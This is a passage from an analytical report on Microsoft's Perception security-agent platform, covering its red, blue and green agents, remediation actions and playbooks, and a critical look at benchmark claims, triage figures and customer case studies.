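With the bus, agents don't have to wait for another team to read a ticket or repeat the previous agent's analysis. But the bus passes along mistakes as quickly as correct findings. If the blue agent confuses Maria with another Maria in accounting, the red and green agents will work on the wrong account. Forrester warns of such cascading failures and notes that agents may take a different path each time they run. A failure may therefore be hard to reproduce.

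One safeguard would be to have another agent challenge each finding before it is passed on, as MDASH's debater agents do. Microsoft's launch post and product page describe no equivalent in Perception, and they don't explain how the system settles a disagreement between two agents. It is also unclear how much freedom the orchestrator has. A playbook largely sets the sequence in advance, but when someone types a goal into chat, the system must decide which agents to use and in what order.

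The harness also manages the agents' identities and permissions. Montenegro says it does this through Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing AI agents.

### From an agent's decision to a changed system

Red agents find attack routes, blue agents issue verdicts and green agents propose fixes, but these outputs protect nobody until the actuators change something in a real system.

At launch, the actuator layer was the vaguest of the six. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a research firm that follows the company, reported that Microsoft officials gave no specifics on how actuators would work. The officials said only that actuators would connect agents to actions and help defenders strengthen security while staying in control.

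In most such systems, the agent produces a structured request, such as "isolate this laptop". The harness checks whether the agent may do that and whether a person has to approve it. If the request passes, the harness sends it to the product that manages the laptop. Aleš Holeček, Microsoft Security's chief architect, told CRN that Microsoft's huge base of installed sensors can also carry out remediation, so the top and bottom layers of the stack are partly the same software. A program that reports suspicious activity on a laptop can also cut that laptop off from the network, and Microsoft doesn't have to persuade customers to install anything new.

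By November, Microsoft had named more of the actions, and they vary a lot in how much they change:

- **Containing an account or isolating a device.** This can stop an intruder immediately. Microsoft lists both as responses that the Attack Investigation Agent may recommend.
- **Installing a patch.** The Risk Reduction Agent, which is in preview, coordinates patching through Intune, while the IT department keeps control of when and where the patch goes out.
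- **Shielding a vulnerability.** When a team can't patch yet, the same agent can apply a narrow, temporary protection. Microsoft's illustration is a SQL database server with a publicly known flaw.
- **Proposing a code change.** The GitHub fix from the launch demonstration changes nothing in the running software until a developer accepts it.

Shielding is meant to protect systems after a flaw is known but before it can be fixed. Microsoft says the function uses threat intelligence and details of the customer's own systems to choose the narrowest protection that works. The announcement doesn't specify what the protections are. This matters to database administrators because blocking a whole network port could stop the payroll run, while blocking one type of malicious request may go unnoticed.

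The launch post and product page also don't explain what happens when an action fails partway, for example because the laptop is switched off or another administrator reverses the change. Microsoft has since said that the Risk Reduction Agent tracks progress until an exposure is closed, which covers some of these cases. After a successful fix, the sensors should record the new state and the context layer should update. In the invented example, the line between the file server and the reporting server would disappear from the map. If it were still there the next day, someone would have to check whether the fix had failed or the map was out of date.

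Microsoft calls this loop a "continuous learning system". An updated map gives the next agent better information, but the launch post doesn't say whether Microsoft also trains Perception's models on what happens in customers' systems.

### Using Perception from Defender, Intune or a command line

Staff mainly use Perception through the Defender portal, the website where many SOC analysts already work. They can start a playbook or a chat there and follow the session. Techzine's *Microsoft announces Perception for more security context* describes Perception as a framework within Defender rather than a new environment. In November, Microsoft added access through the Intune admin center, so the people who manage devices can ask, for example, which machines are missing the latest security update. Microsoft says Perception uses each person's own permissions there, so the answer contains only data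 they could already see.

Techzine also reported that organizations can use Perception from the command line, where people type instructions instead of clicking through a website. Forrester explained that this works through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI programs to tools. The server lists the actions that an AI program can call, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. A developer might ask a coding assistant to check a web application for routes an attacker could take, and the assistant could pass the job to Perception without the developer opening Defender.

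Microsoft's launch post and current product page mention neither the command line nor the MCP server. Microsoft has also separately announced an MCP service on the Sentinel platform, which helps customers build their own agents for triaging alerts. It is unclear whether that service shares anything with Perception's server. A buyer who wants to use Perception through its MCP server should ask which actions the server offers, including whether it can isolate a device or only read data about it.

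## What do the red, blue and green agents do?

Red, blue and green are teams that had at least eight named agents between them by November, although Microsoft's product page advertises "three specialized agents", one for each color. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Perception è ora generalmente disponibile* (2026), an article on an Italian technology blog, lists all eight, and Microsoft's posts describe most of them in more detail.

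| Agent | Team | Input | Output | Status in November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recon Agent | Red | The organization's systems | A map of openings an attacker could use | Generally available |
| Web App Pen Test Agent | Red | A web application the organization has authorized for testing | Weaknesses, with severity and proof | Preview |
| Alert Triage Agent | Blue | An alert | A verdict with reasons | Generally available |
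| Attack Investigation Agent | Blue | A confirmed threat | A timeline, the extent of the damage and recommended responses | Generally available |
| Threat Intelligence Agent | Blue | An article about a threat | Structured findings | Generally available |
| Detection Authoring Agent | Blue | A threat to detect and the organization's own records | A proposed detection rule | Generally available |
| Posture Prioritization Agent | Green | Known exposures | A ranked list with reasons | Generally available |
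| Risk Reduction Agent | Green | An exposure to fix | A coordinated patch or a temporary shield | Public preview |

Six of the eight agents had left preview, counting the Posture Prioritization Agent. Microsoft's post for Intune users lists that agent as released, but Kovacs's summary doesn't.

### Red agents: finding a way in

The Recon Agent maps an organization's attack surface, meaning every point where an intruder could try to get in, and the weaknesses it finds there. In the invented company from the previous section, it would ideally report the administrator password saved on the file server before anyone stole Maria's login.

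An opening on a map is still only a suspicion. A firewall that the map doesn't show might block the route, for example. The Web App Pen Test Agent deals with this by testing. A penetration test is an attack on a system with its owner's permission, to find out which weaknesses are real. According to Spcnet.it, the agent looks for four kinds of weakness in a web application:

- faults in how users log in
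- faults in the interfaces that other programs use to reach the application
- injection, where the application mistakes a visitor's input for a command
- faults in the application's own business rules, such as a shop that accepts the same discount code twice

For each weakness, the agent reports the evidence, the affected addresses, a severity rating and a proof of concept, which is a demonstration that the weakness can be exploited. The proof of concept matters most to the developer, who can use it to reproduce the weakness and confirm that it exists.

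Microsoft says red agents "find and validate" possible paths to compromise. Based on Spcnet.it's descriptions, the Recon Agent does most of the finding, and the agent that validates flaws in web applications was still in preview in November.

### Blue agents: from an alert to a detection rule

The Alert Triage Agent decides whether an alert is a real threat and explains why. Microsoft says the agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue.

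This agent probably predates Perception. In May, Microsoft's documentation described a Security Alert Triage Agent in Security Copilot, which extended the older Phishing Triage Agent to some identity and cloud alerts. The documentation came out before Perception, so it doesn't link the two agents, but their names and jobs are nearly identical.

Phishing was a sensible place to start. Microsoft wrote in 2025 that analysts often receive hundreds of phishing reports from staff each week, and that each can take up to 30 minutes. At 30 minutes each, 300 reports would take 150 hours, or nearly four 40-hour work weeks. Each report also concerns a single email, whereas judging an unusual sign-in may require knowing where the employee is and what they normally do. Forrester had heard positive feedback from users of the phishing agent, but cautioned that Perception is much more complex.

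The Attack Investigation Agent investigates the threats that triage has confirmed. It reads records from devices, accounts, email, cloud services and Active Directory, the system many companies use to manage accounts on their own networks. It then reconstructs the sequence of the attack, identifies what the intruder compromised and recommends responses, most urgent first. The order of these responses can matter a lot. If the SOC isolates Maria's laptop before containing her account, the thief can keep using the password from another machine.

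Since this agent works on confirmed threats, the Triage Agent can do more harm by dismissing a real threat than by confirming a harmless alert. Confirming a harmless alert leads to an unnecessary investigation, but a dismissed threat may not be investigated until the intruder sets off another alert.

The other two blue agents prepare for attacks that may not have reached the organization yet. The Threat Intelligence Agent reads articles about threats, and since November these can come from outside Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *threat protection*, a page of posts for Defender users, the agent extracts attackers' behaviors, their techniques and indicators, which are specific traces such as the internet address an attacker used. Indicators are easy to search for but go out of date quickly, because an attacker can switch to a new address in minutes. Behaviors are harder to turn into a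 search but stay useful longer, because changing them means changing how the attack works.

The Detection Authoring Agent writes detection rules in KQL, the language Microsoft's security products use to search records, and fits them to the customer's data. Spcnet.it reports that the agent also runs each proposed rule against the customer's past records to estimate how many alerts it would produce. If a rule matches 900 times in 30 days of records, the SOC can expect about 30 more alerts a day. An analyst can then tighten or reject the rule before it adds too many alerts to the queue.

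Spcnet.it gives a simplified example of such a rule. To catch someone who guesses a password, it looks for accounts with more than 20 failed sign-ins from one address within 15 minutes and also a successful one. But the rule doesn't require the successful sign-in to come from the same address or to come after the failures. If a criminal tried and failed to guess Maria's password while Maria worked normally, the rule would report a break-in. Checking the rule against old records would probably turn up many such false alarms, and an analyst could then add the two missing conditions.

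The same test is much weaker evidence of whether a rule catches attackers. A rule that matches nothing in the past 30 days may be precise or broken. To find out which, someone has to run it on records of the attack. A red agent could in principle produce those records by safely imitating the attack.

### Green agents: ranking exposures and fixing them

The Posture Prioritization Agent decides what to fix first. Microsoft says the agent scores each exposure on how likely an attack is, how much harm it could do, how important the affected system is, how easy the weakness is to exploit, whether an attacker could reach it, and how many resources it affects.

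Suppose a test machine with no network connection has a flaw with the highest severity rating, and a public web server with access to the customer database has a moderate flaw. A team that sorted by severity alone would fix the test machine first. Scores for reachability and importance should move the web server ahead of it.

The agent also looks for single fixes that reduce risk in several places. If 40 machines each hold a saved copy of the same administrator password, changing that password makes all 40 copies useless. A list organized by machine could show this as 40 separate tasks.

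Microsoft lists the criteria but not their weights. The criteria overlap, since an attack is more likely when a weakness is easy to reach and exploit, so a simple sum could count the same fact two or three times. The agent explains each ranking and names the critical systems involved, which gives staff something to check.

The Risk Reduction Agent acts on exposures like these by coordinating a patch through Intune or applying a temporary shield. Intune mainly manages staff devices such as laptops and phones, so a buyer should ask how the agent handles servers.

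Intune has another agent, the Vulnerability Remediation Agent, which turns ranked risks into plans for IT staff to approve. Its job overlaps with the Risk Reduction Agent's, and Microsoft's post doesn't explain clearly how they divide the work. The Intune agent lets the IT department see why the security team wants a fix, which a ticket often leaves out.

Microsoft has also begun scoring the risk of AI agents themselves. A preview function called Dynamic Agent Risk scores each agent on how securely it is configured, what it can access, how much harm it could do and whether its actions are drifting away from its task. It covers other companies' agents as well as Microsoft's.

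### Playbooks and triggers

A single agent produces one part of a result, such as a verdict or a ranking. In a playbook, Perception coordinates several agents in a set sequence to produce a larger result that the team can review and act on.

In a course offered during the preview, Nanfor, an IT training company, recommended deciding whether to use a playbook by counting the areas of work a situation involves. A single suspicious email involves only triage, so one agent is enough. News of a campaign against the organization's industry involves threat intelligence, attack paths, detection and the ranking of weaknesses, so a playbook is worthwhile.

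Either a person or a trigger can start a playbook. An analyst can start the "Protect against a threat" playbook directly from one of Microsoft's threat articles in Defender. It checks whether the organization's existing protections cover the threat, and it can create custom detections to supplement the built-in ones. Pulapaka promises the same kind of result in the ARTEX post. The Risk Reduction Agent's "Reduce exposure risk" playbook handles the fixes.

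Triggers matter most for alerts, because they remove the wait for an analyst. An invented evening at Maria's company might go like this:

1. At 20:10, Defender raises an alert about a sign-in to Maria's account from an unfamiliar country.
2. The alert matches a trigger, which starts the triage playbook.
3. The Triage Agent checks the sign-in against what it knows about Maria and concludes that the threat is real.
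4. That result starts the investigation playbook. The Attack Investigation Agent finds a new mail-forwarding rule and a connection to the file server, and recommends containing the account.
5. At 20:40, an analyst opens the alert and finds the verdict, the timeline and a recommendation waiting.

Microsoft confirms that triggers can start both playbooks and the agents can handle several attacks in parallel. The times above and the automatic step from triage to investigation are made up, since Microsoft doesn't say exactly what can set off each trigger.

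In this example, the trigger saves up to half an hour of analysis, but the thief still has the account at 20:40 and keeps it overnight if the analyst doesn't look until morning. A trigger therefore helps most when somebody is on duty to approve the response, or when the organization lets the system contain accounts without approval.

Each agent must be able to use what the previous one produced, so the Threat Intelligence Agent turns an article into structured findings instead of a summary. A summary like "The attackers abused remote access" would leave out details the Detection Authoring Agent needs, such as which kind of access was abused and what it looks like in the records.

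### The launch demonstration, from threat report to pull request

Forrester's account of Microsoft's launch demonstration describes what each team of agents did but not the web application, so the version below uses an imaginary online shop with a flaw that lets one customer open another's invoices.

1. **A threat report arrives.** It describes attackers stealing customer records from online shops. Blue agents evaluate the report, decide that it is relevant and pass it to the red agents.
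2. **Red agents look for a path.** They survey the shop's website, scan it for vulnerabilities and work out which routes an attacker could take. One route leads to the invoices.
3. **Blue agents rank the path.** They investigate the possible attacks and put this one near the top, because the page is public and the invoices contain home addresses.
4. **Blue agents write a detection.** The new rule raises an alert when one account opens an unusual number of other people's invoices.
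5. **A green agent proposes a fix.** It changes the code so that the shop checks who owns an invoice before displaying it. The agent then submits the change on GitHub as a pull request.

The code change prevents the theft but may take days to reach the live site. Until then, the shop relies on a detection rule, which can start working within minutes but only reports the theft.

A pull request shows developers which lines would change, and many companies run automatic tests on each one. If a developer accepts the change, someone still has to install the new version on the live site. Forrester's account of the demonstration ends with the pull request, before any of these steps. It also doesn't mention a red agent returning to check that the path is closed, which would be the natural last step.

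Forrester warned that AI features often have limits that appear only in real use, such as a lack of business context. In the imaginary shop, the accounting staff might need to open every customer's invoices. A fix that showed each invoice only to its customer would be good security but would stop the accountants from working. The accountants' need for access might not be clear from the code alone, so the developer's review matters.

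The demonstration is a fair picture of how the three colors are supposed to cooperate, but it didn't match what customers could buy in November. The red agent that tests web applications was in preview. Spcnet.it doesn't mention code changes among either green agent's tasks, and instead attributes automatic pull requests to MDASH, which is separate from Perception and was also in preview. A customer would therefore have needed at least two preview components to repeat the demonstration.

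### Vulnerability shielding

Shielding is meant for flaws that a team can't patch yet. Spcnet.it reports that Microsoft cited a case in which about 29 million internet-facing services running PHP, a common language for websites, were still exposed almost two weeks after a disclosure.

A shield blocks the attack but leaves the flaw in place. Security teams have done this by hand for years and often call it virtual patching. A common tool is a web application firewall, which checks each request before it reaches a website and blocks those that match a rule. For example, if attackers exploit a flaw by sending a very long username, a rule can block any username over 200 characters.

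The Risk Reduction Agent appears to work partly in this way. According to Spcnet.it, the agent can propose changes to firewall rules on Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that receives web traffic on behalf of customers' sites. But Microsoft's own example of shielding is a vulnerable SQL database server, which an intruder already inside the network could reach without passing through a web firewall. Microsoft must have another kind of protection in mind for that case.

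A good shield is hard to write because a rule that is too narrow misses slightly altered attacks, while one that is too broad blocks legitimate customers, perhaps including someone whose username is a very long email address. An agent that can read both the technical details of the flaw and the organization's normal traffic would have an advantage, because it could test a proposed rule against real requests before applying it. Microsoft doesn't say whether the agent does this.

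A shield can also stay in place too long. Once the attack stops working, the patch seems less urgent, and a rule meant for a weekend may still be there a year later. By then, nobody may remember what it protects, so an administrator could remove it while tidying up and expose the flaw again. The Risk Reduction Agent tracks open exposures, which should help if it counts an exposure as closed only after the flaw is patched.

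### How complete was the find-and-fix cycle?

Microsoft was already advertising a complete cycle when the preview opened in August. On its product page, it promised that "a finding becomes a fix" and described actuators as producing real effects, "not just a recommendation". TechRepublic, drawing on Microsoft's announcement, wrote that the green agents take corrective actions.

The preview seems to have contained less than that. Nanfor's course listed six areas of work for the agents, none of which involves repairs: threat intelligence, triage, investigation, detection engineering, attack path analysis and posture prioritization. The course description is limited evidence, since it may have left out a function that some customers had. But early in November, Microsoft itself advertised a live demonstration in which agents moved from uncovering risk to "a prioritized plan for protection", which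 also stops short of repair.

The six agents that became generally available two weeks later closely match Nanfor's six areas, if the Recon Agent counts as attack path analysis. Microsoft seems to have spent the autumn finishing the parts it had already previewed, while remediation moved into preview.

In November, a customer using only the finished parts could find openings, triage alerts, investigate attacks, write detections and rank exposures, but someone else had to fix the exposures. With the preview parts switched on, Perception could also coordinate patches, shield flaws that were waiting for a patch, and track each flaw until it was closed.

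One cycle was nearly complete without them. The "Protect against a threat" playbook can start with an article and end with a new detection, and the agents that read the article and write the detection rule had both left preview. A new detection improves a SOC's protection but doesn't fix the underlying weakness.

The cycle can be complete even if it requires human approval. If the Risk Reduction Agent prepares a patch and an administrator approves the installation, the system has still carried a finding through to a fix. The cycle is incomplete when staff have to take the ranked list, open another product and do the repair themselves. In November, customers who avoided preview features still had to do this, and many large organizations avoid those features on important systems.

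The missing part is also where many defenders need the most help. Spcnet.it reports that one of the figures Microsoft used to promote the November release was that organizations fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws in 2025. Those flaws were already public and at the top of most priority lists. A better ranking would have done little for a team that knew what to fix but couldn't fix it, so the Risk Reduction Agent may matter more than the six agents Microsoft released before it.

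## What evidence is there that it works?

The most prominent result at Perception's launch was MDASH's score of 95.95% on CyberGym, using MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4. Microsoft later clarified how it had counted successes, and its score on the public leaderboard is almost ten percentage points lower. The main evidence on Perception's own agents is the experiences of two customers and a figure for how many alerts the agents can triage.

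### What a CyberGym task involves

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,507 tasks that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built from flaws that developers had already patched. The flaws come from 188 open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the video software FFmpeg. In each task, an AI agent receives the source code from before the patch, a working copy of the program and a short description of the flaw. It must produce an input, such as a malformed file, that triggers the flaw.

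The description has a median length of 24 words, while the median project has 387,491 lines of code. In one example, the agent learned from the description that a named function for reading MNG files, an animated image format, has a flaw that appears when one kind of data block is shorter than five bytes. The agent searched the code for the function, found a sample MNG file and installed a tool to look at its raw bytes. The first malformed file it built didn't crash the program, but the program crashed after the agent added a single zero byte.

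The benchmark software scores the result by running the input on the unpatched and patched versions of the program. Both contain sanitizers, checks that force a crash when a program misuses memory. The agent succeeds only if the input crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one. If both crash, the agent has probably hit a different flaw, and the task counts as a failure.

Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. In 2025, the best combinations of agent and model completed only about 20% of the tasks. According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, Anthropic's Mythos reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies now claim more than 90%.

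There is also some evidence, from a comparison of just two models, that models with higher benchmark scores find more real bugs. Wang and colleagues had agents search 431 projects without any descriptions to guide them. GPT-5, which had done better on the benchmark, found 22 previously unknown flaws, and GPT-4.1 found seven.

### 96%, 90% or 86%?

The day after the launch, Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reported Microsoft's claim of 96% on CyberGym, 12 points above Mythos. Microsoft has since added an editor's note to its launch post and now labels the 96% an "any-crash score", which counts an input if it crashes the program through any flaw. For example, if a task describes a flaw in how a media player reads images and the agent's file crashes the part that reads audio, that counts as a success under the any-crash score but not under CyberGym's own rule.

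In a clarification dated 13 August, Suleyman and Gallot also gave MDASH's results on two stricter measures. The last column shows each percentage as a number of tasks.

| Measure | What counts as a success | MDASH's score | Tasks out of 1,507 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any-crash | An input that triggers any flaw | 95.95% | 1,446 |
| Target (any-of) | At least one of the agent's inputs triggers the described flaw | 90.4% | about 1,362 |
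| Final submission | The one input the agent picks triggers the described flaw | 86.3% | about 1,300 |

So on about 84 tasks, MDASH crashed the program without ever reproducing the flaw it had been asked for. On roughly 60 more, it apparently produced a correct input but chose another one as its answer, or Microsoft threw out the result as a doubtful case. (Microsoft says it filters out crashes that the scoring software might wrongly accept.)

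A crash from some other flaw can still be useful, since defenders would want to know about that flaw too. But the number of crashes is a poor measure of discoveries. In the 2025 experiments, the agents produced 759 inputs that crashed patched versions of programs. Only 35 still crashed the latest versions, and removing duplicates left nine new vulnerabilities.

Microsoft's rivals were almost certainly scored on a stricter measure. In May, CyberGym's website ranked entrants by how often they reproduced the described flaw. The chart in Suleyman and Gallot's post still shows MDASH's 95.95% beside scores of 83.2% to 85.6% for four other models, and the clarification identifies only MDASH's score as any-crash.

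MDASH's leaderboard score of 86.3% is now well behind the top scores. On 26 August, TrendAI (2026), a business of the security company Trend Micro, announced that it had taken first place with 97%, though it may not have used the final-submission measure. The previous leader had posted 93.2% on 8 August. In an accompanying article, TrendAI listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5%.

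Microsoft's original claim puts MDASH 12 points ahead of Mythos's 83.8%. The lead falls to 6.6 points if Mythos's score allows several candidate inputs, as MDASH's 90.4% does, and to 2.5 points if Mythos's score is for final submissions. MDASH leads in every case, so Microsoft's claim to have beaten Mythos holds, but the margin is smaller than originally claimed.

Even the smaller margins may partly reflect different numbers of attempts. Under CyberGym's May rules, a task counted as solved if any one of several attempts succeeded. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, reported that an earlier version of Mythos got its 83.1% with a single attempt at each task. Microsoft doesn't give the number of attempts for MDASH in its post or model card.

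MDASH is also a system of agents, while Mythos is a single model. TrendAI credits its own 97% to the system around its models and says about 30% of its proofs involved no calls to a language model. A buyer choosing between finished systems may not care where the ability comes from, but this comparison can't show that Microsoft has the better model.

At this level, a difference of a few points may not mean much. depthfirst argues that the standard form of CyberGym is saturated, because some of the remaining failures come from mismatched descriptions, scoring quirks and similar faults. It thinks a difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark. Every vulnerability in the benchmark was also public by April 2025, 15 months before Microsoft's launch, so recent models could have been trained on the vulnerabilities and their patches. Wang and colleagues found no significant sign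 of this effect, but the models they tested solved fewer than one task in eight.

Microsoft's model card also says that replacing 80% of the models in MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash raised the score from 88.4% to 95.95%. The card doesn't label either number as any-crash. If the 88.4% was a score for reproducing the described flaw, the fair comparison is with 90.4%, and the improvement is 2 points rather than about 7.5. Matching the old score with a much cheaper model would still be a good result, so the cost figure is more interesting than the improvement in score.

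### Half the cost of what?

Microsoft has given two estimates of how much the small model can take over from GPT-5.4. Suleyman and Gallot put it at up to 90% of tasks, and Weston, in Axios, put it at roughly 95% of the work. These may be measures of different things, since a tenth of the tasks could easily account for more than a tenth of the work.

To see what such a split could save, suppose GPT-5.4 is ten times the size of the small model and costs ten times as much per task, so that a task costs one unit on the small model and ten on GPT-5.4. Both ratios are assumptions, because Microsoft doesn't give GPT-5.4's size in these posts.

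- Sending 100 tasks to GPT-5.4 would cost 1,000 units.
- Sending 90 to the small model and 10 to GPT-5.4 would cost 90 + 100 = 190 units, a saving of 81%.
- With Weston's 95%, read as a share of tasks, the bill would be 145 units, a saving of almost 86%.

Microsoft claims a saving of only about half. The simplest explanation is that its baseline was MDASH's previous best configuration, which used GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex as well as GPT-5.4. At least GPT-5.4 mini is presumably cheaper than GPT-5.4. If the old setup had already sent 69 of every 100 tasks to a model as cheap as the new one, its bill would have been 69 + 310 = 379 units, about twice the new bill of 190.

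Hard tasks also tend to take longer. If each of the 10 hard tasks used five times as many tokens as an easy one, the new arrangement would cost 590 units, compared with 1,400 for GPT-5.4 alone. The saving would drop to 58% even against the most expensive baseline. Price also may not follow size. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash uses only a small part of its parameters at a time, so its size could mean either the total or the number in use, and neither determines what a supplier charges.

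Microsoft's post makes two different claims about cost. Near the top, Suleyman and Gallot promise results at "50% of the cost of leading models". Further down, they describe the saving relative to MDASH's previous configuration, which is a narrower claim and the one they specify. Todd Thiemann, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, repeated the broader claim in August and attributed it to Microsoft. Omdia has business relationships with technology vendors. The published comparison doesn't show that MDASH costs half as much to run as a system built on Mythos.

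The saving is also given only as a percentage, with no actual price. A team that wants to scan its code every night needs to know the cost per million lines or, better, the cost per confirmed flaw.

### How much of this applies to Perception?

Very little of it does. A better MDASH helps customers who write their own software, but CyberGym doesn't test the rest of Perception's work.

The biggest difference between CyberGym and work in a SOC is that every CyberGym task contains a real vulnerability, so an agent never has to decide that nothing is wrong. Most SOC triage consists of that decision, and a system could score 100% on CyberGym and still be very bad at it. For example, when Maria, the salesperson in the earlier examples, signs in from an unfamiliar country, the agent has to work out whether she is on holiday or a criminal has her password.

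CyberGym also covers a narrow kind of flaw, memory errors in programs written mainly in C and C++. These errors account for a large share of the most severe vulnerabilities, but the launch demonstration dealt with a web application, and the EvilTokens attacks needed no faulty code.

The usual CyberGym test skips part of the job of finding flaws, because the agent starts with a description of the flaw. GPT-4.1 solved about 9% of the tasks with the description and 3.5% without it. The Windows flaw described in the first section is better evidence of what MDASH can do on its own. MDASH found it in code that Microsoft was still shipping to customers.

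CyberGym also doesn't test repair, and as Montenegro put it, "finding is not defending." An agent passes a task by crashing a program and doesn't have to write a patch. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test from the same Berkeley group that covers discovery, proof and patching across 920 vulnerabilities. A result for MDASH on that benchmark would be much better evidence of whether it can fix code, but it wouldn't show whether Perception's green agents can patch 3,000 laptops without breaking the payroll software.

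The model card includes a few results closer to a SOC's daily work, and they are weaker. Without the rest of MDASH, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash scored 0.553 on a test of threat intelligence and 0.33 on one of malware analysis. It scored 0.314 on CVEBench, in which an agent tries to exploit flaws in web applications, and zero in all three categories of ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits. The zeros may partly reflect refusals, since Microsoft trained the model not to carry out offensive tasks. Microsoft also says the model may do better inside MDASH alongside other models. Still, it is now one of the models listed for Perception, and the 96% is a poor guide to its performance on these tests.

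### What does triaging 80% of the queue mean?

Microsoft says the Triage Agent gives a verdict on about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. This figure at least describes Perception itself, but an agent that guessed at random could give a verdict on every alert, so the figure doesn't show how many of the verdicts are right.

In this invented example, a company has 1,000 alerts and the agent triages 800 of them. Eight of the 800 are real attacks. The agent catches 95% of the real attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless alerts.

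| | Flagged as a threat | Closed as harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real attacks | 7.6 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Harmless alerts | 39.6 | 752.4 | 792 |
| Total | 47.2 | 752.8 | 800 |

The agent flags about 47 alerts, of which fewer than eight, or 16%, are real. Harmless alerts outnumber real ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 5% of them produces far more false warnings than real ones. Cutting that rate to 1% would make almost half of the flagged alerts real.

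This would still be a useful agent. The analysts have 47 alerts to look at instead of 800, and those include most of the real attacks. But if the queue fills up like this every day, the agent closes an alert about a real attack every two or three days.

Buyers need two figures from Microsoft: the share of real attacks that the agent catches and the share of harmless alerts that it flags. Overall accuracy would be misleading. The agent in the example gives the right verdict on 95% of the alerts, but a program that closed every alert without reading it would be right 99% of the time and catch no attacks.

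If the 200 alerts that the agent doesn't triage are the difficult ones, the 80% it does triage could be a small part of the work. Suppose an easy alert takes an analyst two minutes and a difficult one takes 30. The 800 easy alerts would take about 27 hours and the 200 difficult ones 100 hours. The agent would then save analysts only about a fifth of their triage time, minus the time they spend checking its verdicts.

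A particular customer's alert queue may also differ considerably from the "typical" one. An organization whose staff report hundreds of suspicious emails a week has many of the kind of alerts that Microsoft automated first, while a factory with old machines and unusual software may have far fewer.

### TÜV SÜD and Insight Enterprises

The most concrete evidence comes from two companies that tried the Attack Investigation Agent during the preview. Their accounts appear in Microsoft's *How TÜV SÜD and Insight Enterprises are using Project Perception* (2026).

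One weekend, a Kubernetes cluster started raising alarms at TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company with more than 30,000 employees. (Kubernetes is software that runs applications across a group of machines.) Karsten Bode, an IT security architect there, said an administrator and an analyst had spent around two hours on the problem when the team started the agent. About 15 minutes later, the agent returned findings the team could use to resolve it.

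The agent ran for approximately 15 minutes after two people had already spent two hours investigating, so the investigation took at least two and a quarter hours in total. At the end of the post, Microsoft incorrectly describes this as cutting a two-hour investigation phase by two people to approximately 15 minutes. Nobody ran the agent at the start, when it would have had two hours less activity to read and might have needed more time or found less.

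The comparison may understate the agent's advantage, because the two people hadn't finished. Bode thinks the agent saved "additional hours" of work, which is a useful expert estimate but not a measurement. Bode doesn't say whether the alarms came from an attack, or whether later work confirmed everything the agent found.

The other company, Insight Enterprises, came closer to a test when its security team compared the agent's findings with its own in a case of ClickFix, an attack in which a fake error message persuades someone to paste a harmful command into their own computer. The agent reached the same conclusions and saved roughly 30 minutes on work that normally takes about 90.

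This account is the better of the two because somebody checked the answer. The saving is also smaller, which makes it easier to believe. An hour of work remained, and anyone planning staffing around Perception should probably count that hour as well as the agent's running time. But this is one case, and ClickFix is a well-known trick that leaves a fairly recognizable trail. Insight is also a major Microsoft partner, so it has commercial reasons to praise the product.

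Will Pocknell, the company's director of cybersecurity, also starts several investigations at once through Perception's MCP server and has Copilot summarize the findings. This at least confirms that the server Forrester described exists and that a customer can use it for real work. Running investigations in parallel could save more time than speeding up any single one, if analysts can review the results fast enough. Copilot's summary makes the review quicker, but it puts another AI system between the analyst and the evidence.

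Microsoft chose both customers and published both accounts a week before it started selling the finished product. Readers can't work out a success rate from two successes, because they can't know how many other investigations went badly or produced nothing useful. Neither account covers the red or green agents. In the November announcement, Bode also praised the Triage Agent for covering many incidents and making "the right threats available to analysts", but gave no error rate.

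Montenegro reported a claim from the launch that one Perception workflow compresses roughly 146 hours of specialist time, more than three and a half 40-hour weeks for one person. That is nearly 300 times the saving at Insight, though the two figures cover different jobs. A long workflow that crosses several teams could well involve that many hours. To make the number useful, Microsoft would need to show whether specialists had done the same job by hand and how long people now spend reviewing the result.

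### What outsiders want to see

United Nations University published its assessment days after the preview opened, based on what Microsoft had documented. It named performance, governance and economics as the areas that remained largely unproven, and it suggested seven questions for customers to answer during the preview:

1. Does Perception find meaningful risks, compared with existing scans, penetration tests and past incidents?
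2. Does it improve investigation time, repair speed and analysts' workload?
3. Do the approval steps hold up during a realistic incident?
4. Are the running costs sustainable and predictable?
5. Can the organization limit each agent's permissions tightly enough?
6. Can auditors review and export every decision, approval and outcome?
7. What happens when something goes wrong, and can staff reverse it?

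The accounts from TÜV SÜD and Insight address only the part of the second question about investigation time, though the matching conclusions at Insight are also a little evidence of quality. In August, the university excused Microsoft for not having published a track record because the preview was so new. That excuse was less convincing by the November release, when the preview had been running for three and a half months.

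TechRepublic suggested that companies trying the preview measure investigation accuracy, false-positive rates, the time analysts spend on review and the share of recommendations they have to correct. The correction rate would be especially useful for Microsoft to collect from its preview customers, and much of the data should already exist because sessions record people's approvals and interventions. But a low rate could mean either that the agent is usually right or that tired analysts have stopped checking.

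Customers can do some of this testing themselves, but the obvious method, rechecking a random sample of closed alerts, is weak. Suppose the company in the invented example rechecks 100 alerts picked at random from those closed in a month and finds no attacks. Even if the agent had missed every attack, only about 1 in 100 closed alerts would be real, so the analysts would still find none about one time in three.

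Planted attacks are a much stronger test. A red team could safely imitate 60 attacks, mix them into ordinary activity without telling the analysts, and count how many the agent dismisses. If it catches all 60, the company can be about 95% confident that the agent misses fewer than 1 in 20 attacks of that kind. To measure false alarms, the company could run the agent on several hundred old alerts that its analysts have already investigated, without showing it their verdicts.

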